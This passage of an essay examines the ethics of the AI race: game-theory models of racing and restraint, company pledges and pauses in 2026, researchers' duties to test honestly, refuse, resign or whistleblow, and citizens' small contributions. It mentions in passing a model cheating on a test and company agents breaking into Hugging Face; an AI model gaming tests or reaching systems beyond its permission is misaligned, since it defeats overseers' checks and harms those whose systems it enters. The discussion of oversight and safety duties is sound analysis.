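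If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory would be more dangerous. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose total safety. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with *μ* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
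|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. But when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost none.

These percentages are not estimates of real risk, because the race includes no customers, courts or agreements. Also, the harmful information is about capability, whereas knowing whether a rival keeps its safety promises could make both companies more careful.

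### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or hold back, and their payoffs are as follows:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. Company A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3. If A thinks B is 60% likely to hold back, A will race, even though it would hold back if it trusted B more.

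Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing gives A an expected 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* it expects from holding back, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 each they would get if both held back. Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

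Trust can solve the first game. If both companies promise to hold back and inspectors can confirm that they do, neither has a reason to cheat. In the second game, a believable promise from B only makes cheating more tempting, so the payoffs have to change. A fine of 1.5 for racing would make holding back best for A whenever *p* is above 1/2, and a fine of more than 2 would make it best whatever B does. Inspections can sometimes change the payoffs too. If they would expose cheating early enough to cut the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3, the second game becomes the first.

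Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the first game: high trust (*p*), a large shared gain from cooperating (the 4), little to lose if the other side cheats (the 0), little to gain from cheating (the 3) and a large shared loss if everyone cheats (the 2). For example, if A could discover B's cheating early enough to score 1 instead of 0, A would need to be only 50% confident that B would cooperate, not 67%.

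Whether AI companies would rather win a reckless race or all be cautious together depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who rates the risk of catastrophe as highly as Amodei does should not prefer winning such a race to joint caution. Executives who warn of catastrophe are in effect saying that they would hold back if their rivals did too. If they are sincere, trust and inspection could achieve a great deal even without fines. But their investors may not share their fears, and Amodei and Altman do not control every rival.

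The companies also compete over many rounds, since they release new models every few months and can respond to what the others did last time. This usually helps cooperation, but Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, with less opportunity to punish cheating or reward restraint.

The payoffs describe only what is good for the companies. An employer might save money by locking the fire exits, but the savings would not make locking them permissible. If racing is in a company's interest, we can predict that the company will race, but it might still wrong the people it puts at risk.

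### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

A company may say that it wrongs nobody because its restraint would achieve nothing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The general form of the excuse is:

(i) If we do not release this system, a rival will release one that is equally dangerous.

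(ii) So holding back would not prevent any harm.

(iii) It is not wrong to do something dangerous if holding back would not prevent any harm.

Therefore it is not wrong for us to release it.

Whether (i) is true depends on the company and the date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei believes the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If the leader withholds a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems, hospitals probably gain a few months to repair their software. The excuse is more plausible for a company in third place whose rivals already sell something just as dangerous.

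Even then, (ii) doesn't follow, because the rival's system will usually exist alongside the company's own, not instead of it. If each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, releasing both raises the chance of at least one disaster to 19%. The company needs to show that a second system adds no risk, for example because criminals can already download the same program for free.

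Most people would also reject (iii). A pharmacist who sells poison to a man she knows is planning a murder can't defend herself by pointing out that the shop across the road would have sold it to him. A utilitarian might have to accept her defence if the victim would certainly have died anyway, but would still ask whether her refusal might have persuaded the other shop to refuse too. A rights theorist would say the victim has a claim against each seller.

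The excuse has a further problem when every company uses it at once. Suppose A and B would each release a dangerous system if the other did not. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing, and both go ahead. Yet together they could have prevented all the harm. Under premise (4), they share a duty in this situation. Even if A could not have prevented the harm alone, that does not explain why A never proposed to B that they both stop.

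A better defence is that someone worse will build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can make AI safer than it would be without the company. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract staff and customers, which pressures others to copy them. Not every company can use this defence, because they can't all be more careful than their rivals, and a company that does use it must actually be careful.

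This defence can succeed. Suppose a reckless company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A careful one joins the race and adds a 2% risk of its own, but its example cuts the reckless company's risk to 5%, so the total falls to about 7%. If the competition also makes the reckless company hurry, so that its risk falls only to 9%, the total rises to almost 11% and the careful company should have stayed out.

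So the defence depends on how the careful company affects its rivals, which is hard for outsiders to measure. Amodei says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, those companies almost always take more interest in it. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards a safety standard he considers far too low.

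### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops while close rivals carry on may lose its influence and achieve little. But under the new rule, Anthropic would promise to pause only when it has little to lose by pausing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a selfish leader who knows its rivals' capabilities similarly takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. If every company adopted the rule, none would have to pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to be careless.

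Companies did hold back later in the year without a guarantee that others would. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that month after its own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution, since its agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Still, these decisions count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to hold back alone.

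Amodei's September essay treats restraint as a job for several parties. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Amodei wrote that the agreement between companies would need government support because some forms of it are legally difficult.

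Altman said he agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

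Later in September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it can increase trust among the companies but does not punish one that cheats. This might be enough in the first game but not in the second. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives a discouraging precedent from aviation. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

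In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. A sincere company might do the same, even though it looks hypocritical. If it thinks its rivals are only 50% likely to hold back, then in the first game it has a reason to race while asking everyone to stop. To find out whether it means what it says, we have to see whether it will give something up.

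On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give up at least six weeks by postponing the main training of its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones.

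Anthropic's six-week pause is a real but limited sacrifice. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects will continue and make up for some of the delay, although Amodei says he will extend the pause if he is not satisfied by January. A short delay is still a sensible start when trust is low, because Anthropic risks losing only six weeks' ground to its rivals and can see how they respond before it risks more.

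A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They propose judging when a model reaches a threshold by measures including perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would have to reveal something about how capable their models are. In the race Armstrong and colleagues describe, such disclosure makes a disaster more likely, so it may be safer to give the figures to an independent inspector than to competitors.

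An inspector needs enough access to notice cheating, though. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. Companies understandably want to keep evaluators from passing secrets to rivals. But if evaluators can't see how a company trains its models, they can't confirm that it has slowed down.

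### Cartels, China and small competitors

Cooperation between competitors often harms everyone else. If two supermarkets stop undercutting each other, both make more money and their customers pay higher prices. Laws against cartels exist to prevent this. Askell and colleagues reply that AI companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research and development.

This is a good defence of shared safety tests, but Amodei also wants to limit the rate of progress, which is a large part of what AI companies compete on. A slowdown could save them billions of dollars in computing costs while patients wait longer for new medicines. The companies should not be able to approve their own agreement to slow down. A government could permit it for a fixed period, publish the terms and forbid the companies to discuss prices or divide up customers. Outsiders would then have a chance to object,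 though the agreement might still not benefit the public.

Another objection is that careful companies will lose their lead to less careful ones. Anthropic's six-week delay is unlikely to cause this, because it is less than a quarter of even a six-month lead over China. The longer slowdown in Amodei's September essay might. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese companies are six to twelve months behind and keep up their present pace, a slowdown that long would let them reach those levels first.

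A slowdown that long therefore requires China to join it or slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. In the race model, this could help or hurt. A larger lead allows the leader to be more careful, but restrictions may also increase enmity, which makes both sides less careful. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* has already called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". But Chinese companies may depend partly on copying American advances, in which case a slower leader would also slow them down. thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the worry about China is manageable.

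American start-ups have a similar complaint. Anthropic raised about 81 billion dollars when it sold shares to the public in November, so it can afford evaluators and a six-week delay that might ruin a smaller company. Some readers thought Amodei's first essay was marketing ahead of that sale. He may have had that motive and still be right about the danger, but the possible conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules.

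Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge because a race with fewer teams is usually safer, but mergers would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology. It is better to keep the competitors and base the rules on what a system can do. A start-up whose model can hack into hospitals should have to test it as thoroughly as Anthropic would, because the company's small size doesn't make patients any safer. Most start-ups don't build such models and could be exempt.

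### What a company owes alone

Some precautions are worth taking whatever anyone else does. If a company tests its own model and fixes the faults, the model becomes less dangerous even if every rival tests nothing. Testing takes money and time, but a restaurant that can't afford a refrigerator still has no right to serve old chicken just because its competitors do. So a company owes the public adequate testing whether or not its rivals do the same. If the tests show that a system would expose people to an unacceptable risk, the company has a duty not to release it.

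This second duty could be expensive, and someone might object that it will drive careful companies out of business. But a careful company can often sell a weaker model, restrict access or help others defend themselves against its rivals' systems. If none of this is enough, it might argue that its presence lowers the total risk, as in the example where the risk falls from 10% to 7%. However, the people it endangers have not agreed to this strategy, so the company would have to show that the strategy works, and so far the evidence is mostly its own account.

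A company's duty to disclose also largely holds whether or not its rivals disclose anything. A warning about a flaw in widely used software helps a hospital even if no other company issues one. Accident reports and methods for making models safer are also useful when only one company shares them. But a company need not announce how quickly its next model is improving, because doing so might only encourage rivals to hurry.

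The duty to repair harm does not depend on rivals either. If an AI agent damages a clinic's records, the clinic needs them restored and its losses compensated, however carelessly other companies behave. thezvi quotes Amodei saying that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from this. That is a sensible minimum, but a company might also owe repair when it was careful and unlucky, like someone who accidentally spills water on a friend's laptop.

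Long pauses, limits on how capable models may become, and limits on using AI to build better AI lose much of their benefit if rivals carry on, so a company owes these only once enough others will join. Not every rival has to join, since a slowdown by the two or three leaders would already gain some time. Until enough will, the company owes a serious attempt to bring them in. This follows from the duty Collins describes to take the first steps towards a group that can act. "We will stop if everyone else does" is too vague. The company should say which rivals have to agree, how long the pause would last and who would check that they comply.

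Amodei gives three reasons against stopping AI development: authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a fair question. If the answer is yes, rivals and governments know what they need to offer him. If it is no, the behaviour of rivals is not his main reason for continuing, and he has to defend his claims about benefits and safety.

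When one company holds back first, the others owe more. After Anthropic's delay, OpenAI and Google can no longer say that nobody else will wait, and they have some evidence that Anthropic would keep to an agreement. If they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, they will teach every company that restraint is a mistake. In the second game, though, a company gains the most from racing when its rival holds back.

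## What AI researchers and employees owe

A company can use a rival's pause to get ahead only if its own researchers agree to do the work. This gives those researchers some power over the outcome, and perhaps duties that other citizens don't have.

### Why they may owe more

An engineer who watches a model cheat on a test knows something that regulators may not learn for months, if ever. She also helps build the model, while most citizens contribute little or nothing. She therefore bears a larger share of the responsibility than a member of the public, under the principles of both ability and desert.

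AI staff are also hard to replace in large numbers. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) cites Haydn Belfield's finding that AI researchers and engineers have bargaining power because demand for them exceeds supply. One person rarely has much of this power, but several hundred together might. Reis adds that governments would often rather rely on powerful companies than restrain them, which makes pressure from employees more important.

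These obligations don't apply equally to all employees. A chief scientist with valuable shares can afford to lose her job. But as Abdalla (2025) points out in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, a junior engineer on a work visa who loses his job might have to leave the country. Premise (2) only requires people to prevent wrongs when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, so it requires less of the engineer.

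### From honest testing to resignation

Abdalla describes how Chan, a computer science student, distinguished moral obligations from moral aspirations in 2020. People are blameworthy if they neglect an obligation, such as the duty not to build AI that enables genocide. An aspiration, such as choosing the research that does the most good, is admirable but optional. The duties of AI staff are mostly obligations when they require little sacrifice, and become harder to insist on as the sacrifice grows.

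Of the duties AI researchers have, honest testing requires the least sacrifice. A researcher who leaves three failed tests out of her report misleads everyone who relies on it, including the board that decides on the release, and she cannot justify this by pointing to what rivals do.

Asking employees to raise concerns is a modest demand, even if doing so may annoy a manager. The duty includes checking that the warning reached someone who could act on it. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's early warnings did not reach all the leaders who needed them.

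A researcher who publishes carefully may lose credit for a discovery. Suppose he finds a phrase that makes every leading model explain how to produce nerve gas. Publishing it immediately would help attackers, but if he never publishes it, the companies have less reason to fix the fault. Security researchers often tell the company that makes the product first and publish after a deadline, and that seems right here too. He should not call a result dangerous merely because it embarrasses his employer.

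An engineer who refuses a task can lose a promotion or her job. She should still refuse if a manager tells her to switch off a safety monitor so that a training run finishes sooner. She doesn't have to prove that anything will go wrong, just as a pilot who doubts an engine can refuse to fly without proving that it will fail.

Reporting wrongdoing to an outside authority is more serious, because it may reveal legitimate secrets and harm colleagues who did nothing wrong, so an employee should normally try internal channels first, unless those channels are useless or the danger is urgent. But if a company is hiding a serious danger from a regulator, loyalty to the company is a poor reason to keep quiet.

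Resigning usually costs the most, and people who agree about the danger disagree about whether anyone owes it.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the AI race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to take such a risk.

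Coxon worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before he owned any of its shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure increased.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior staff tended to be more worried than junior staff. He blamed commercial incentives and the belief that rivals would be less responsible.

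Hubinger shares most of Coxon's beliefs about the danger, so they disagree mainly about what people who hold those beliefs should do. Coxon had two reasons for leaving, one about complicity and the other about influence. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he first thought "I can't be part of this anymore", and only later concluded that his resignation could be useful.

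### The case for leaving

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden. Thousands of airmen took part, and hardly any made a noticeable difference to the destruction. Kutz argues that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference they make individually. A researcher therefore can't excuse herself by saying that the company would have finished the model without her.

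This argument assumes the company is doing something wrong. A researcher who thinks her company lowers the total risk from AI will reject that assumption. But a researcher who agrees with Coxon that the company is gambling with people's lives and helps it anyway is in a position much like the airmen's.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes, whether she acts knowingly and voluntarily, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. On this account, a pretraining researcher is much more complicit in a reckless release than a cook in the company canteen. Some activists are stricter. Abdalla describes Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer who believed he was complicit in the company's work for Israel although he did not work on military technology.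 Ibraheem also argued that organising protests inside a company does not absolve its workers indefinitely.

Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can sometimes be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps abroad, where they took control of the camps and diverted aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed for a time to treat the sick. Staying helped the killers as well as the patients, but leaving would have abandoned the patients. So complicity is a reason to leave, but other reasons can outweigh it.

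### The case for staying

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and that this advice ignored the importance of George's deepest commitments.

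People make the same argument about AI. The online post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges employees to quit. One commenter, who thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill us all, replies that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research but care far less about the danger. The commenter thinks it would be better to stay until many employees are ready to demand a pause together.

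The argument works better for some jobs than for others. If Hubinger left and his successor looked less carefully for deception, Anthropic's models might become more dangerous. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and a less worried person doing the same work would probably not make them much more dangerous than he did. So Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay. (A critic could reply that safety researchers make a reckless company look respectable, which would weaken Hubinger's case.)

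People can also deceive themselves about their influence. Every employee can imagine a worse replacement, just as every company can imagine a worse rival, and a high salary makes it easier to accept one more compromise. An employee who stays for the sake of influence should therefore decide in advance what would make her leave, because if nothing would, she is probably staying for another reason. She might decide to leave if the company releases a model that failed its safety tests, or if managers reject every objection she makes for a year.

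Researchers who leave for a more careful company may still add to the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and one of them, Benjamin Mann, has said they felt safety was not the priority there, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026). Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint and now works at Anthropic. Coxon thinks Anthropic is locked in the same race, and he has left the industry.

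### One resignation and forty refusals

Suppose 100 equally productive researchers are working on a dangerous model, which they would finish in a year. The company replaces anyone who resigns or refuses to continue. The first replacements take ten weeks to find and train, and after that the company can add at most two people a week. If fewer than 70 researchers are working, the project stops.

If one researcher leaves, the company loses ten weeks of her work, which the whole team can make up in a tenth of a week.

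| What the researchers do | Delay to the project |
|---|---:|
| One resigns | 0.1 weeks (about 17 hours) |
| 40 resign one at a time, a week apart | 4 weeks |
| 30 refuse together | 5.1 weeks |
| 31 refuse together | 12.3 weeks |
| 40 refuse together | 16.4 weeks |

If forty people refuse together, they delay the project about four times as long as they would separately, because the company can't replace them fast enough to keep it going. The thirty-first refusal alone adds seven weeks. A researcher who expects about 30 colleagues to refuse therefore has a strong reason to join them, while one who expects to act alone might achieve more by staying.

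The researchers could each promise to refuse if at least 30 others do. But as with promises between companies, they could all make this promise and still wait for someone else to organise the refusal.

The example leaves out rival companies and the automation of research. A delay at one company achieves less if its rivals carry on, so researchers would do better to organise across several companies. AI may also soon replace many of the researchers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that Anthropic's models already write most of the code the company adds to its own software. If a project could continue with 30 people, 40 refusals would no longer stop it. Employees who wait to use their bargaining power may therefore lose it.

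The example also leaves out publicity, which may be the main effect of a single resignation. Coxon's thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint. Amodei called for slower development a few days later, but he had already signed a letter on the subject in July, so the resignation may have had little influence on him.

### What employee protests have achieved

In 2018, Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter and questioned managers at company meetings. Google then decided not to renew the contract. It also cancelled Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after protests, including a senior scientist's resignation.

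Abdalla searched American newspapers for reports of worker actions at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025 and found 153. Leaks to the media and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was pay and working conditions. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, and Abdalla says successes have become rarer too. Companies have retaliated against activists and written contracts that bar the companies from cancelling in response to pressure from workers.

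Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare the likely impact and risk of different tactics. Only five people completed all the comparisons for a given question. Respondents thought quitting was risky and less effective than most other tactics, though they thought quitting in protest was much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. They rated leaks and strikes more highly. These opinions do not show which tactics worked. Newspapers also probably missed many failed protests.

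Employees have continued to protest against military uses of AI. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. British staff at Google DeepMind have since decided to unionise, partly because of military contracts. American law makes unionising harder because employers can delay recognising a union for months or years, according to an article in IPS Journal.

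In the largest recent effort, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They warned that automating AI research might make AI advance faster than people can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research, including technical methods and governance rules.

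The letter asked only for the means to slow down later, though some news reports described it as a call for a slowdown. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying they did not want a pause. Signing was probably not very risky, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, and Anthropic publicly welcomed the letter. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute and that Meta declined to comment.

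The letter could still be useful as a first step. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. It also helps to establish common knowledge among employees. Someone who will refuse a dangerous task only if 30 colleagues join her can now see the names of many people who share her concern, but she can't tell from the letter whether any of them would risk their jobs.

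### Who gave researchers the right to decide?

Nobody elected researchers such as Coxon and Hubinger, so a critic could say that a few thousand well-paid specialists have no mandate to decide how fast AI should develop. The executives they work for are also unelected, but that does not give the researchers a mandate.

Warning people does not require one. Coxon gave the public information and left others to decide what to do with it. Someone who issues a warning does have a duty to be accurate. Coxon was careful to say he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, but he was less careful when he wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, since he also said that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake.

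Refusing to do a task does not require a mandate. A doctor who refuses to take part in an execution is not deciding whether the country should have the death penalty. The government can look for someone else, and voters can keep the law or change it.

Sabotage is different because it imposes an outcome. An employee who secretly altered a model's values, or released the model because she trusted it more than she trusted voters, would take the decision away from everyone else. Abdalla's survey participants rated violence and sabotage as the most effective group of tactics, but even if they were right, effectiveness would not give anyone the authority to use those tactics. Sabotage also usually depends on secrecy, so other people cannot object in time to stop it.

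A mass refusal is a harder case. If the 31 researchers in the example are the only people with the necessary skills, they can stop the project even if most voters want it. They still do not owe the public their labour, but their conditions for returning to work matter. Asking for an independent review before the project continues is easier to justify than insisting that the model adopt their own political views. *Pacing the Frontier* meets this standard well because it calls for tools that would let governments and companies slow AI down, without deciding when they should.

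### Legal protection for whistleblowers

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, even though refusing put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that the law gave him little protection. Also in 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

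Retaliation is also difficult to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a case discourages other employees from speaking up, whether or not the firing was retaliatory.

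California has partly filled the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let staff report such dangers anonymously inside the company. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, not posts on social media. The law would probably not protect a pretraining researcher who did what Coxon did.

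In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report a breach to a company or an authority and, in some circumstances, such as imminent danger, people who go public. It does not protect people who report a danger when no rule has been broken.

In the United States, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that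 Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Congress had still not passed the bill in early November.

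## What citizens and governments owe

A voter who wants Congress to protect AI whistleblowers can write to her senator, but one letter almost certainly won't change his vote. Most of what citizens could do about AI seems to be like this. If her letter makes no difference, she appears to have no duty to write it. Every other voter can reason the same way, so the public as a whole would owe nothing.

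The objection applies to efforts that work only when many people make them, but people still have a duty not to wrong others directly. A teenager who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate can't excuse it by saying that the internet is already full of such images.

### One complaint in ten thousand

Parfit (1984) replies in *Reasons and Persons* that very small contributions can matter. He imagines 1,000 wounded, desperately thirsty men in a desert, and 1,000 people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. After the first 100 pints, no man would notice the thousandth of a pint that each further pint adds to his share. If a contribution that nobody notices relieves no thirst, the men must be just as thirsty after 1,000 pints as after 100. That is absurd, so some contributions must help even though nobody can perceive the difference.

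Small chances matter too when the stakes are large. Parfit cites an estimate that one vote in a large marginal state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. He takes the population to be 200 million, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit each American would get from that candidate winning. Anyone who cares about other people should vote if this expected benefit outweighs the trouble of voting.

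Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, extends this to cases with a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, but the order is for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. Complaints can work the same way. If a regulator acts once for every 10,000 complaints about AI systems, and each action protects 10,000 people, then one complaint protects

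1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 person

in expectation, which is an excellent return on ten minutes' work. If the regulator needed 50,000 complaints but then protected 50,000 people, the answer would be the same, so the person complaining doesn't need to know the threshold.

Kagan's calculation assumes that the total is as likely to land on a threshold as anywhere else. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we often know the total is unlikely to be near one. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 if he sold more than 18,000, but he has never come close, so one more sale has virtually no chance of making him print more. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack, which absorbs the effect of any single purchase.

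A regulator could easily be like Richard. If it acts only when it receives 10,000 complaints in a year, and it has never received more than 2,000, one more complaint achieves almost nothing. Now suppose that after a scandal the total is certain to finish within 100 of the threshold, and every number in that range is equally likely. One more complaint then has about a 1 in 200 chance of triggering the action. If the action would protect 10,000 people, that complaint protects about 50 people in expectation. How much a complaint achieves therefore depends on how many other people complain.

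Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept the T-shirt example but doubt that ordinary markets are like it. They cite an estimate that if people bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. If every one of those purchases had an expected effect far below 0.76 chickens, they could not add up to that total. So unless a shopper has reason to think her purchase is unusually ineffective, she should expect it to have roughly the average effect. This reply depends on large numbers making a difference, which is an empirical question about each institution, since a regulator with no staff, for example, might ignore a million complaints.

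Parfit originally had another answer. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference, but he argued that each person acts wrongly because together they kill him. Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim that we need to consider what people do together. He now thought that someone deciding what to do need only ask which of her own acts has the best expected effects. If his later view is right, citizens' duties fit the individualist premise (4*) better than the original premise (4).

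On either view, Budolfson's objection is a reason to choose one's efforts carefully rather than do nothing. A lone complaint to an unresponsive office may be worthless, but another hundred complaints can make a difference when a consumer group has already collected 9,900.

### Finding problems and asking for reasons

Some contributions are useful no matter how few people make them. If one claimant is the first to notice a flaw in the welfare office's software, that discovery matters even if nobody else complains that year.

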